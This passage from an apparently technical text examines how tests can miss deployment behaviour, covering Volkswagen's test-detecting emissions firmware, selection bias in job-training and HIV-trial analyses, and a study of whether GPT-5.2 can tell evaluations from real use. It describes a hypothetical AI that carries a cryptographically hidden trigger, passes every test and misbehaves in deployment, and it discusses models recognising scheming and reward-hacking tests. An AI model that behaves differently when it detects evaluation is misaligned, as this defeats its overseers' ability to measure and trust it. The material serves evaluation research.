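Even with that condition, the proof has a gap. It covers evaluators who try to reverse the function, compute it forwards or guess at random, but not those who can name a matching pair without knowing the key. RSA, a trapdoor function, raises π to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number. If π is 1, the result is 1 under every key, so the pair (1, 1) is always a trigger, and an evaluator could try it first. The theorem therefore doesn't hold for every function that meets its assumptions. The idea still works if a digital signature of x replaces π, because cryptographers design signature schemes so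 that nobody without the key can produce any valid pair.

The repaired result would show that, in principle, a system can pass every test a realistic evaluator could devise and still misbehave on every deployment input. This works only if someone builds the check into the model, someone attaches a valid signature to every real request, and the evaluator never sees a real request. An evaluator who obtained one, with its signature, could send it to the model and set off the trigger.

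## Car emissions tests and software that recognised them

Systems A and B are invented, but for at least six years Volkswagen sold diesel cars that worked much like B. Software in the engine's control unit inferred from sensor readings whether the car was in a laboratory test, and kept emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx, a group of air pollutants) low only while a test seemed possible. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of evading its emissions tests.

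### The drive on rollers

In the laboratory, a car's wheels turn on the rollers of a chassis dynamometer while the car stays in place. A driver follows a profile that sets the car's speed at every second, and instruments measure the exhaust. The main US profile, FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h.

Regulators publish these profiles and standardise the conditions so that any independent laboratory can repeat the test. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li et al., 2017) points out that manufacturers therefore also know exactly what a test looks like.

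### What the software checked

Contag and colleagues reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the firmware, the program stored in the control unit, and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. They couldn't be certain the documents were authentic, but they checked key parts against the code.

The program keeps a yes-or-no variable called the "acoustic condition", where yes means that a test may be under way. When the engine starts, the program sets it to yes if the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure are within certain limits. In one version, the temperatures had to be between −50 °C and 140 °C and the pressure at least 795 hPa, which is normal at about 2,000 metres above sea level, so nearly every trip began in test mode.

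The program then checked for evidence that ruled out a test. It left test mode when a set time had passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough, or when the engine had completed a set number of revolutions. From about May 2007 it also compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. For each of several known tests, the firmware held two curves giving the shortest and longest distance a car following that test should have covered by each moment. Once the car's distance had fallen outside each pair of curves at least once, the program switched to road mode.

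The number of pairs grew from five to seven and later to ten. Some of the later pairs were loose enough to fit many kinds of driving, and one matched ten known test cycles. Firmware from December 2014 for the Volkswagen Passat added a steering check to three of the pairs. The program treated the car as outside the pair if the driver held the steering wheel more than 20 degrees from neutral for about a second, which there is no reason to do on rollers. By then, California's regulator had already begun to investigate Volkswagen's emissions.

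In road mode, the program used different settings for fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation. Recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, which reduces NOx but produces more soot. The soot collects in a filter and wears it out. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, while the rules required 120,000. Less recirculation on the road would make the filter last longer but release more NOx.

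### Inputs, indicator and support

Here an input x is everything the car's sensors have recorded since the engine started. The acoustic condition is the test indicator t, which the software computes from x. The value of t is 1 throughout a test and becomes 0 at some point in most ordinary trips.

The test and deployment distributions have practically no exact inputs in common, because nobody on a real road follows the FTP-75 profile second by second without steering. This lack of overlap would be harmless, as with the exact text of prompts, if the car's behaviour depended only on speed and load. But it also depended on t, and the tests contained no driving with t = 0.

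Ordinary driving included both values of t, but laboratory tests included only t = 1. When t was 1 on the road, such as in the first minutes of a trip, the car ran as it did in the laboratory. Contag and colleagues note that a defeat device (the legal term for such a mechanism) can tolerate mistaking road driving for a test, because the car is then merely cleaner than its maker intended. Mistaking a test for road driving could expose the scheme. The uncovered share u is therefore the share of driving that happens after the software has ruled out a test.

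Much simpler indicators can also distinguish tests from ordinary driving. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, to stop the engine from stalling. This raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit, but laboratories at the time tested cars with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

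Contag and colleagues found a timer in the Fiat 500X's software. After 1,600 seconds, the software made the engine clean the car's NOx trap less often, and the trap works only if it is cleaned regularly. The European laboratory test of the time lasted 1,180 seconds. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a test. A timer can keep the reduced cleaning out of tests without detecting them, as long as every test ends before the timer runs out.

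### The road measurements of 2014

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on roads in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) gives the results without naming the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens. These two had the same engine, but one controlled NOx with a trap and the other by injecting urea into the exhaust, as the third car did.

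The cars carried portable instruments over five routes. The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre. The limit was 0.043, though it legally applied only in the laboratory.

| Drive | Volkswagen with trap | Volkswagen with urea | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Los Angeles highway, 70 km | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles city, 26 km | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
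| Foothills and mountain road, 59 km | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego city, 21 km | 1.480 | 0.675 | not driven |
| San Francisco city, 27 km | not driven | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Differences in driving explain little of this gap. The Los Angeles city route closely follows the streets that engineers used to develop the FTP profile. Traffic averaged 24 km/h, slower than in the profile, but the two Volkswagens emitted about 45 and 50 times as much NOx as in the laboratory. Cold engines emit more NOx, but the road drives started with warm engines and FTP-75 includes a cold start. The soot filter's periodic cleaning also raises emissions, but it did not occur in either of the trap car's runs on that route.

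Thompson and colleagues found no fault codes in any of the cars, and took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that the two Volkswagens had no malfunction. Their possible explanations for the difference in emissions between the two cars that used urea included a different control strategy, an undersized catalyst and an attempt to save urea fluid. Measurements on the road showed that the laboratory figure did not apply there, but couldn't show why.

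The Volkswagen with urea was also driven nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. It averaged 0.26 g/km, six times the limit, but met the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Even a road test could have missed the problem if it had covered only those stretches.

ICCT (2014) later combined these measurements with European data, for a total of 15 diesel cars and 97 trips over more than 6,400 km.

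### What reweighting would have returned

Suppose an analyst had only the laboratory results and wanted to adjust them to ordinary use. The analyst could weight city driving at 55% and highway driving at 45%, the shares that the US fuel-economy label assumes. FTP-75 could represent city driving, and US06, a faster laboratory cycle, could represent highway driving. Thompson and colleagues found that the mix of speeds in US06 was similar to that of their highway route.

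On US06, the Volkswagen with the trap emitted about 0.068 g/km and the one with urea about 0.001, excluding runs in which the soot filter was cleaning itself. The weighted estimate for the trap car is 0.55 × 0.022 + 0.45 × 0.068, or about 0.043 g/km, which is at the limit for the city cycle (US rules set a separate, looser limit for US06). The estimate for the urea car is about 0.009. Applying the same weights to the Los Angeles city and highway routes gives 0.82 g/km for the trap car and 0.60 for the urea car.

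| | Reweighted laboratory results | Same weights, road results |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with trap | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Volkswagen with urea | 0.009 | 0.60 |

Reweighting the two cycles could not have corrected the estimate, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest input. For the trap car, no mix of the cycles gives more than 0.068, and the car's lowest average on any road route was nine times that. For the urea car, every mix is far below the limit.

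Dividing the laboratory drives more finely, for example by weighting each second according to speed and engine load, would not give an estimate of what the cars emitted on real roads, because every second comes from a car in test mode. It would estimate how much the cars would emit on those roads if they never left test mode.

Testing more cars would not have helped either. US rules already required tests of cars that had been driven at least 50,000 miles, but those tests were also run on laboratory rollers, where t was again 1.

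### Europe's road test

Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was looking for a better test. Thompson and colleagues describe the two options it considered promising, which were random speed profiles in the laboratory and road tests with portable instruments.

Random driving profiles would have defeated the stored curves if they differed enough from the known cycles. They would not have defeated a check based on the steering wheel, because the car would still be on rollers. A road test changes both the driving profile and the steering. It also changes things that nobody has identified as clues, which is a large advantage when the tester doesn't know what the software responds to.

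Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a road test, called Real Driving Emissions, in addition to a laboratory test. The original version accepted only trips at temperatures from −7 °C to 35 °C and rejected those on which the driver accelerated too hard or too gently. These limits make results comparable and keep a manufacturer from failing because of one reckless driver. However, conditions outside them, including hard acceleration and severe cold, have zero probability of being tested, so the road test also has structural positivity violations.

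Many diesel cars have a "temperature window", outside which the software reduces exhaust gas recirculation, an emission control. The Brussels Times' *Dieselgate* gives 10 °C as an example of the lower edge. Standard laboratory tests run at about 20 °C to 30 °C, so they never reach such an edge. A road test can reach it, but only on a cold day. If nearly all approval trips take place in mild weather, cold driving is a near violation under road testing, rather than the structural violation it was in the laboratory. Road tests under the original rules still cannot reach a control that changes at −10 °C.

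A small uncovered share can cause a larger error here than in the earlier examples. The worst-case interval there had width u because a failure rate cannot exceed 100%, but emissions per kilometre have no such obvious limit. Suppose a car emits 0.04 g/km in the 95% of its driving that the road test covers and 1.5 g/km, roughly the trap car's figure on the mountain route, in the other 5%. Its average is then 0.113 g/km, nearly three times the test result. To compute a worst-case bound, an analyst would first need an engineering estimate of how much the engine can emit with its emission controls off.

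Software may also be able to recognise a road test. In the 2014 study, the instruments and two occupants added 305 kg to the Volkswagen with the trap, and a car that can sense its load could in principle respond to that. Regulators can make testing harder to recognise by measuring the exhaust of passing cars from the roadside, since those cars carry no test equipment.

### What courts count as a defeat device

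Courts have had to decide whether temperature windows are legal. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that temperatures below 15 °C are normal in the EU, so emissions controls that weaken below 15 °C do so in normal use. According to Insurance Journal (2022), the court said that such a device might be legal if it prevented serious engine damage that could cause an accident, but not if it operated for most of the year. Volkswagen replied that its window began at 10 °C and that exhaust gas recirculation stayed fully active below that.

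In August 2025, the same court ruled on another Volkswagen case, this time from Germany. It held that official approval of a car does not excuse an unlawful defeat device (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability*, 2025). Approval does not necessarily mean that the authority accepted the manufacturer's view of the device. One of the two cars in the case got its temperature window from a later software update, and the court held that manufacturers are also liable for defeat devices installed this way. Updates create a separate problem for testers, because results from the old software are weak evidence about the new software, even if the tests covered every road condition.

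The English courts have taken a narrower view of what counts as a defeat device. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* concerned claims by about 1.6 million people against several manufacturers. In July 2026 the court held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making emission controls work better when it does. Weaker controls outside test conditions did not by themselves amount to a defeat device. The parties had agreed that the cars, made between 2012 and 2017, had to meet the laboratory limits only in the laboratory test.

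The court rejected most of the main allegations but upheld some, including one about a coolant temperature setting in Mercedes cars and one about fuel injection in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. It also said that a broader definition would have covered more devices, including at least one in each lead manufacturer's cars. It scheduled a further trial on consequences and damages for October 2026. In *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Landesgericht Steyr (Austria)* (2026), an Austrian court has asked the EU court how the definition applies to cars with both exhaust gas recirculation and urea treatment.

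The English definition is based on purpose, which makes sense for deciding who owes compensation. As with system B, though, purpose makes no difference to what the tests can show about emissions.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

The proof about systems A and B applies to both cars and language models. Engineers wrote the Volkswagen rule on purpose. Contag and colleagues concluded that Bosch, which made the control unit, wrote the code and that Volkswagen set the values in it. A language model, however, acquires its behaviour in training, so it could end up like B by accident.

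Investigators could also read the Volkswagen rule in the firmware. Contag and colleagues built a program that searched firmware for pairs of distance curves and compared them with published test cycles, taking less than two minutes per file on average. It successfully analysed 924 files and flagged 406 as containing a potential defeat device, of which 333 had at least one active pair of curves. Nobody can yet search a language model's weights this way, because they contain no named variable that records whether a test is under way and no stored curves that describe a test.

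Reading the code can reveal that a rule exists, but it has limits even for cars. The search program looked for distance curves, so it was not built to find the Fiat timer. The High Court also found that desktop analysis without test data was usually not enough to prove that a setting made emission controls less effective.

For cars, that measurement was fairly easy. A car emits NOx on every kilometre, and the two Volkswagens exceeded the limit on all five routes they drove, usually by a factor of ten or more, so a handful of trips was enough. If a language model misbehaves in only one real conversation in 100,000, however, a sample of a few hundred will probably contain no example, and a reviewer may not recognise one that does appear.

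## Job training and drug trials: people the study never included

Engineers could measure what the laboratory had missed by driving the Volkswagens on the road. Analysts of a job-training programme have no such check, because nobody can observe what trainees would have earned without the training. Instead, they often use the earnings of eligible people who didn't take part. *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data* (Heckman, Ichimura and colleagues, 1998) measured how wrong this substitute can be and how much of the error came from people with no counterpart in the other group.

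### Three parts of one error

Their data came from an experiment that randomly denied some applicants training under the US Job Training Partnership Act. These controls were otherwise like the trainees, so their earnings show what trainees would have earned without the training. The researchers also had data on eligible people who had not joined the programme. Neither the controls nor these nonparticipants received the training, so the difference between their average earnings equals the error an analyst makes by using nonparticipants in place of the controls.

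In lecture slides that share the paper's title, Heckman, Smith and colleagues (2023) compare 508 controls with 388 nonparticipants, all adult men. Over six quarters, the controls earned an average of $342 a month less. The experimental estimate of the benefit of training was $44 a month. An analyst who compared trainees with nonparticipants would therefore have concluded that training lowered earnings by about $298 a month.

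In the notation used for tests, p(x) is the share of nonparticipants with characteristics x, because they supply the data, and q(x) is the share of controls, because they stand for the people of interest. Write m_p(x) and m_q(x) for the two groups' average earnings at x. The error is

B = Σ q(x) m_q(x) − Σ p(x) m_p(x)

and it equals B₁ + B₂ + B₃, where

B₁ = Σ q(x) m_q(x) over the x found only among controls, minus Σ p(x) m_p(x) over the x found only among nonparticipants

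B₂ = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] m_p(x) over the x found in both groups

B₃ = Σ q(x) [m_q(x) − m_p(x)] over the x found in both groups.

B₁ comes from people in one group who have no counterpart in the other. B₂ comes from the groups having different proportions of the people who do have counterparts, and importance weights can remove it. B₃ comes from people with the same recorded characteristics earning different amounts in the two groups, which violates the assumption of unchanged behaviour.

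| Part of the error | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| B₁, people without a counterpart | +218 |
| B₂, different proportions | −584 |
| B₃, remaining differences | +23 |
| Total (parts don't sum exactly because of rounding) | −342 |

The $218 is easy to misread because B₁ subtracts one total from another, so it depends on how many people in each group lack a counterpart as well as on what they earn. If every man had earned $100 more, the overall error and B₃ would stay the same, but B₁ and B₂ would shift in opposite directions unless equal shares of the two groups lacked counterparts.

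B₃ is also small partly because it spreads the remaining differences over all the controls, including those with no counterpart among the nonparticipants. A counterpart is a nonparticipant with a similar estimated probability of joining the programme, which the researchers calculated from records such as education and recent employment. Among controls who had counterparts, the average difference was $38 a month. Dividing B₃, $23, by $38 gives the share of controls who had counterparts, about 60%, so about 40% had none. With only 388 nonparticipants, some of these men may have lacked a counterpart by chance.

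Heckman and colleagues conclude that the bias left after a proper comparison is a small part of the conventional measure ($38 against $342) but still substantial relative to the programme's effect, at 87% of the estimated benefit of training. The $38 estimate has a standard error of $63, so the data don't settle whether this bias is positive or negative.

Some matching methods can obscure the missing coverage. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each control with the nonparticipant whose estimated probability of joining is closest, however far away that is. Its average error over the six quarters was $62 when every control got a match, and $77 when the researchers matched only within the region of overlap. Matching every control gave the slightly lower average because its errors in individual quarters, which ranged from −$166 to +$221, partly cancelled. Within the overlap, the errors ranged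 from $34 to $123.

In another comparison, Heckman and colleagues took controls from Jersey City and Providence and nonparticipants from Corpus Christi and Fort Wayne. A more refined matching method left an average error of −$216 a month, compared with $47 when both groups came from all four cities. No city supplied both controls and nonparticipants, so no weights could have balanced the groups on location. Leaving location out of the matching made the groups appear to overlap, but the men being compared worked in different labour markets.

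### An HIV trial and the women outside its range

Drug trials have deliberate gaps in coverage because their eligibility rules exclude some of the patients doctors will later treat. In *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) extended the results of one HIV trial to a broader group of women. They compared patients on two antiretroviral drugs with patients on one, using data from ACTG 175, a trial that recruited in 1991 and 1992. The outcome was the number of CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood after about 20 weeks. HIV destroys these immune cells, so a higher count is better.

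To represent women with HIV in the United States, the researchers used 1,932 participants in the Women's Interagency HIV Study, a cohort with no limits on CD4 count. The trial admitted only people with a count between 200 and 500 at screening. Because counts vary between measurements, the 276 women from the trial had starting counts between 124 and 771. The cohort's counts ranged from 0 to 1,972. About 29% of the cohort fell outside the trial's range, with 20% below it and 9% above it.

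Being in the trial also separates the two groups completely, as the formatting line separated tests from deployment. Zivich and colleagues assume that a woman in the cohort would respond like a trial participant with the same CD4 count, age, race and weight. Trial patients might take their pills more reliably, but being in a trial has no obvious way to change how a drug works in the body.

The estimates of how much a second drug adds to the CD4 count vary widely:

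| Method | Gain in cells/mm³ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result without adjustment | 41 | 5 to 77 |
| Include only women with starting counts of 124 to 771 | 78 | 41 to 115 |
| Include everyone but ignore starting CD4 count | 64 | 18 to 110 |
| Extend a fitted outcome model to everyone | 51 | −47 to 150 |
| Add outside knowledge about the uncovered women | 50 to 94 | 23 to 120 |

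If s is the average gain among the women the trial did not cover, the average gain in the whole cohort is 0.71 × 78 + 0.29 × s, or about 55 + 0.29s. The trial gives no direct evidence about s. Using 78 for the whole cohort assumes that s is also 78.

### Answering for a different population

The estimate of 78 is legitimate if it is used only for women within the trial's range. But doctors still have to decide what to prescribe to women outside that range, and Zivich and colleagues point out that declining to decide is itself a decision. If doctors withhold the second drug from these women and it would have helped them, restricting the analysis has done harm.

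Analysts of non-randomised studies can narrow the population using the propensity score e(x), the chance that a person with characteristics x is treated. Trimming drops people whose scores are close to 0 or 1, for example below 0.1 or above 0.9. Overlap weighting reduces people's influence gradually, giving each treated person a weight of 1 − e(x) and each untreated person a weight of e(x). People with characteristics x then count in proportion to e(x) × (1 − e(x)), which is highest at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1. A treated person with a score of 0.08 gets a weight of 0.92, whereas the usual weight of 1/e(x) would be 12.5.

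Liu and colleagues express both methods with one formula:

E[h(x) τ(x)] / E[h(x)]

Here τ(x) is the average effect among people with characteristics x, and h(x) is how much those people count. Suppose a population contains three groups:

| Share of population | Chance of treatment | Effect | h(x), trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 | h(x), overlap weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 |
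| 30% | 0.08 | 30 | 0 | 0.0736 |
| 20% | 0 | unknown (s) | 0 | 0 |

Trimming gives an effect of 10 and overlap weights give 13. The average effect in the whole population is 14 + 0.2s, which could be far from both. Each method correctly estimates the effect in its own population. An analyst can describe the trimmed population as people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, but it is harder to explain to a doctor which patients an overlap-weighted average describes.

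Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2025), in *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations*, propose dividing the characteristics into two sets. The weights make both treatment groups match the whole population on the first set, but only match each other on the second, so only the first set needs full overlap. The estimate still applies to the original population if the first set contains every characteristic that changes the treatment's effect. This would help little in the HIV example, because the estimated effect varied with starting CD4 count. CD4 count would therefore have to go in the first set, but it is the characteristic that lacks coverage.

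### Extending a fitted model

The estimate of 51 comes from an outcome model, which predicts a woman's later CD4 count from her treatment, starting count, age, race and weight. The researchers fitted it to the trial data and used it to predict outcomes for the whole cohort. Outside the trial's range, the predictions depend on the type of curve the researchers chose. Setting 55 + 0.29s equal to 51 gives an s of about −15, so the extended curves imply that two drugs do slightly worse than one among the uncovered women. The trial provided no evidence for this because it had no participants in those ranges.

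The confidence interval, from −47 to 150, shows that the estimate is very uncertain, but even this interval assumes that the curves keep their form outside the data. Zivich and colleagues use a simulation to show what can happen when they don't. Every simulated trial patient starts with a CD4 count of at most 300, and within that range the benefit of treatment rises in a straight line with the starting count. In one version of the simulation the line continues above 300, while in the other the benefit levels off at 300 and falls above 800. A straight line fits the trial data equally well in both versions.

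In trials of 1,000 patients, extending the line gave an average error of 1.5 cells when the line did continue, and 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. When the line didn't continue, the method overestimated the effect by 25 cells, or 22%, and only 7% of the intervals contained the true effect, compared with 25% in trials of 500 patients. The larger trials did worse because they produced narrower intervals around the same wrong value.

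### Bringing in outside knowledge

To get the range of 50 to 94, Zivich and colleagues used the trial for covered women and outside evidence for the rest. Studies of two-drug treatment gave them no reason to expect it to do worse than one drug. To be cautious, they set the lowest plausible effect at −20 cells for all uncovered women. They set the highest at +150 for women with low starting counts, based on small studies of such patients, and at +100 for women with high counts. The arithmetic is then simple:

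Lowest: 55 − 0.29 × 20 ≈ 50

Highest: 55 + 0.20 × 150 + 0.09 × 100 ≈ 94

This range reflects what we don't know about the women the trial did not cover, and it would remain however large the trial was. The wider interval in the table, from 23 to 120, also includes sampling error.

The answer is only as good as the imported figures, but they are visible, so a reader who disagrees can change them. Adding 10 cells to the assumed effect for women with low counts raises the overall estimate by 2. The overall benefit would disappear only if s were about −190, a harm more than twice as large as the benefit among covered women. Most of the uncovered women started with fewer than 124 cells, so a loss that large is hardly plausible. Sampling error aside, the conclusion that a second drug helps on average is therefore fairly secure, though the size of the benefit is not.

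Zivich and colleagues argue that extending a fitted model also requires outside knowledge, because it is a special case of the same method in which the analyst adds an outside correction of exactly zero and claims to be certain of it. Someone who knows little about the uncovered group could centre the correction on zero but give it a wide range.

Nobody ran the drug trial on the whole cohort, so these estimates can't be checked against a true value. *Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) uses a different example, where the answer can be checked. The GetTested trial had compared two text messages encouraging people to test for sexually transmitted infections. One message offered kits to order online, and the other directed people to walk-in clinics. The researchers removed all the women from the trial data and tried to estimate the effect for a simulated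 clinic where 57% of patients were women.

Among the men, 53% of those offered kits took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those directed to clinics, so the kits raised testing by 32 percentage points. The values the researchers fitted to the full data imply a gain of about 16 points for women and about 23 for the clinic as a whole, ignoring differences in age. Estimates that left women out of the target population or ignored gender were therefore too high. Worst-case bounds would have run from about −44 to +71 points.

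The estimate nearly matched the one from the full data when the researchers added a model of how women differ from men, but it was too high again when they reversed the signs of the model's inputs. The example shows that the method works with good outside knowledge. However, the accurate inputs came from the women the researchers had removed, so it doesn't show that analysts will usually have such knowledge.

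### Assuming that outcomes change gradually

An analyst with no outside studies may still be willing to assume that similar cases have similar outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn this assumption into bounds. They choose a measure of distance d between cases and a number L, and assume that average outcomes never differ by more than L times the distance. For failure rates, this means that

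f(x′) − L × d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x′) + L × d(x, x′)

for every uncovered input x and every covered input x′. The analyst uses whichever covered inputs give the tightest limits. Khan and colleagues prove that uncovered inputs add no further limits on one another, so there is no need to compare them with each other.

Suppose a developer tests a model on documents of up to 10 pages. In deployment, 90% of documents have at most 10 pages, 6% have 12 pages and 4% have 20. The failure rate averages 3.1% across that 90% and is 5% on documents of exactly 10 pages. The developer assumes that each extra page changes the failure rate by at most two percentage points.

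A 12-page document is two pages beyond the tests, so its failure rate is within four points of 5%, or between 1% and 9%. A 20-page document is ten pages beyond them, so its rate is within 20 points of 5%, which means between 0 and 25%. The bounds on the overall failure rate are

Lowest: 0.90 × 3.1% + 0.06 × 1% + 0.04 × 0% ≈ 2.9%

Highest: 0.90 × 3.1% + 0.06 × 9% + 0.04 × 25% ≈ 4.3%

Without the smoothness assumption, the bounds would be 2.8% and 12.8%. The 20-page documents are the rarest but contribute the most uncertainty, because they are furthest from the tests. If the developer also assumes that longer documents never fail less often than shorter ones, the lower bound rises to about 3.3%, since every uncovered document then fails at least 5% of the time.

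The result depends heavily on L. If each page could change the failure rate by ten points, the upper bound would rise from 4.3% to 8.3%. As L grows without limit, the bounds widen to the worst case.

Data can reveal that L is too small but can't confirm that it is large enough, because outcomes could change more sharply in the region without data. Khan and colleagues tried different values of L on a standard yeast dataset with eight features, each ranging from 0 to 1. With an L of 1, the fitted outcomes in the covered region broke the limit in about 21% of samples of 1,000 cases and in every sample of 10,000. With an L of 3 or more, they never did. A cautious analyst might choose a still larger L, but with an L of 5, two cases that differ by only 0.2 in a single feature place no limit on each other's outcomes.

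These bounds also become harder to estimate as the number of features grows. Khan and colleagues derive a convergence rate which implies that halving the mean squared error takes roughly three times as much data with one feature and 32 times as much with eight.

### Why a test indicator breaks the assumption

Smoothness is often plausible in medicine. The researchers who designed ACTG 175 chose the CD4 limits of 200 and 500, and those limits don't affect how a drug works in a patient's body. The drug's effect may well differ between patients with counts of 100 and 400, but we have no reason to expect it to change suddenly at either limit.

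Software can respond to a boundary of this kind, as Volkswagen's did. An analyst who compared only speed and engine load would have judged the laboratory's city cycle similar to the Los Angeles city route, but the cars emitted far more NOx on the route.

Systems A and B show the same problem in numbers. Suppose the developer measures distance by how much of the text differs, and removing the formatting line moves a request by only 0.01. With an L of 1, removing the line can change the failure rate on each request by at most one percentage point. Coding problems then fail between 0 and 2% of the time, and requests for advice between 3% and 5%. If deployment is 30% coding and 70% advice, the overall failure rate must be between 2.1% and 4.1%. This range contains A's true rate of 3.1% but not B's, which is 30%.

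More tests of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because B behaves differently only without the line. B's failure rate on coding problems jumps from 1% to 30% over a distance of 0.01, so L would have to be at least 29 for the bounds to include B. But with an L of 29, the failure rate on one request places no limit on the rate for any request more than about 0.034 away. The assumption would then be too weak to limit much how failure rates vary with ordinary differences between requests, such as length.

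The developer could instead treat the line separately and assume that removing it changes the failure rate by at most k percentage points. The bounds on the deployment rate would then be 3.1% plus or minus k, cut off at zero. This makes the assumption explicit, which a distance based on text does not. But k is the quantity in dispute, and tests that always include the line provide no evidence about it.

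## GPT-5.2: how well tests can be told from real use

The formatting line that separates systems A and B is invented. Real tests of language models differ from real use in many ways at once, most of them unintended. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports how reliably OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use.

### Verdicts on whole transcripts

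The OpenAI researchers collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 answering ChatGPT users and of it taking conventional tests. They gave each transcript, with no other context, to a separate instance of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or from an evaluation. This second instance only classified the finished transcript, which included the first instance's responses.

The tests fell into six groups. Two check for misconduct. The 15 sets of scheming tests cover behaviour such as sabotage and deception, and the three sets of reward-hacking tests give the model a chance to score well by cheating. The other four groups measure ability. SWE-Bench consists of real software problems from GitHub, AIME is a mathematics competition, and MonorepoBench and OpenAI-Proof QA are OpenAI's private sets of coding tasks and questions.

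| Source | Transcripts | Classified as tests | Passed as real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming tests | about 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 |
| Reward-hacking tests | 1,247 | 100% | 0 |
| SWE-Bench | about 3,000 | 100% | 0 |
| AIME | about 1,400 | 99.93% | 1 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 360 | 98.89% | 4 |
| MonorepoBench | 809 | 99.51% | 4 |
| ChatGPT production | about 300,000 | 5.38% | about 284,000 |

Williams and colleagues round the larger sample sizes, so some of these counts are worked out from their percentages.

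The classifier's reasoning showed that it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The production conversations it flagged came mostly from people informally trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with school assignments.

A model might also recognise a public benchmark because its training data contained the questions. This is unlikely to be the main explanation here, since the classifier flagged about 99% of the transcripts from each of the two private sets. A developer could easily remove a cue like the file name, but other cues are part of the task. A competition mathematics problem, for example, is recognisable however the developer words it.

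### Turning the verdicts into weights

Williams and colleagues did not calculate importance weights. The calculation that follows is separate from their work and uses only their published rates.

Suppose a developer sorts transcripts by the classifier's verdict alone and reweights the 10,000 scheming transcripts to match production. About 94.62% of production passes as real use, compared with 0.01% of the tests. The weights are

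Passed as real use: 0.9462/0.0001 ≈ 9,462

Classified as a test: 0.0538/0.9999 ≈ 0.054

The one passing transcript gets a weight of nearly 9,500, while the other 9,999 together get about 538. The squares of the weights sum to about 89.5 million, so the effective sample size is 100 million divided by 89.5 million, or about 1.1. The weighted estimate of misbehaviour is at least 94.6% if GPT-5.2 misbehaved in that transcript and at most 5.4% if it didn't.

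The passing transcript came from the Literature QA set. None of the other 14 sets produced one, including the largest, which has about 6,000 transcripts and tests for sabotage of safety evaluations. A developer who wants to know about that kind of sabotage has no transcript to give the large weight to.

The weight of 9,462 is also very uncertain, because it depends on how often a test passes as real use, and only one test did. If the transcripts were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 1 in 395,000 to about 1 in 1,800, and the weight could range from about 1,700 to 370,000. Transcripts from the same set share a format, so they aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

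When some transcripts in a test pass, the effective sample size is about 1.12 times the number that pass, regardless of how many the developer ran. The 360 transcripts from OpenAI-Proof QA count as about 4.5 equally weighted ones, which is more than the 10,000 scheming transcripts count as. To reach an effective sample size of 1,000 with the scheming tests, the developer would need about 900 passing transcripts and would have to run about nine million to get them.

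None of the 1,247 transcripts in the reward-hacking group passed, so there is no passing transcript to give a large weight to. The 95% upper limit on the true pass rate is about 0.24%, or 0.3% for a group of 1,000. If the true rate were 0.24%, each passing transcript would have a weight of about 390.

If the rate is zero, this is a structural violation, and only the 5.38% of production conversations that the classifier flags have any counterpart in the tests. In that case, if GPT-5.2 cheats in 1% of the tests, the worst-case bounds on its cheating rate in production are about 0.05% and 94.7%.

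### What the verdicts leave open

All of these figures treat the verdict as the feature on which GPT-5.2's behaviour depends, and the measurement doesn't show that it is.

The classifier had an easier job than the tested model because the researchers asked it directly to tell tests from real use and gave it the whole transcript. A model in the middle of a test has seen less and is working on something else. The size of the classifier's advantage depends on where the cue appears. An exam-style question is in the first message, so the tested model sees it from the start. If the cue is an odd tool result late in the transcript, the tested model may have acted before seeing it.

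The verdict also depends partly on what the tested model did, because the transcript includes its responses. Importance weights should depend only on conditions that exist before the model responds. If a transcript looks more like a test once it contains sabotage, sorting by verdict also sorts by behaviour, and the weighted estimate is biased. A classifier that read only the material given to the model would avoid this problem.

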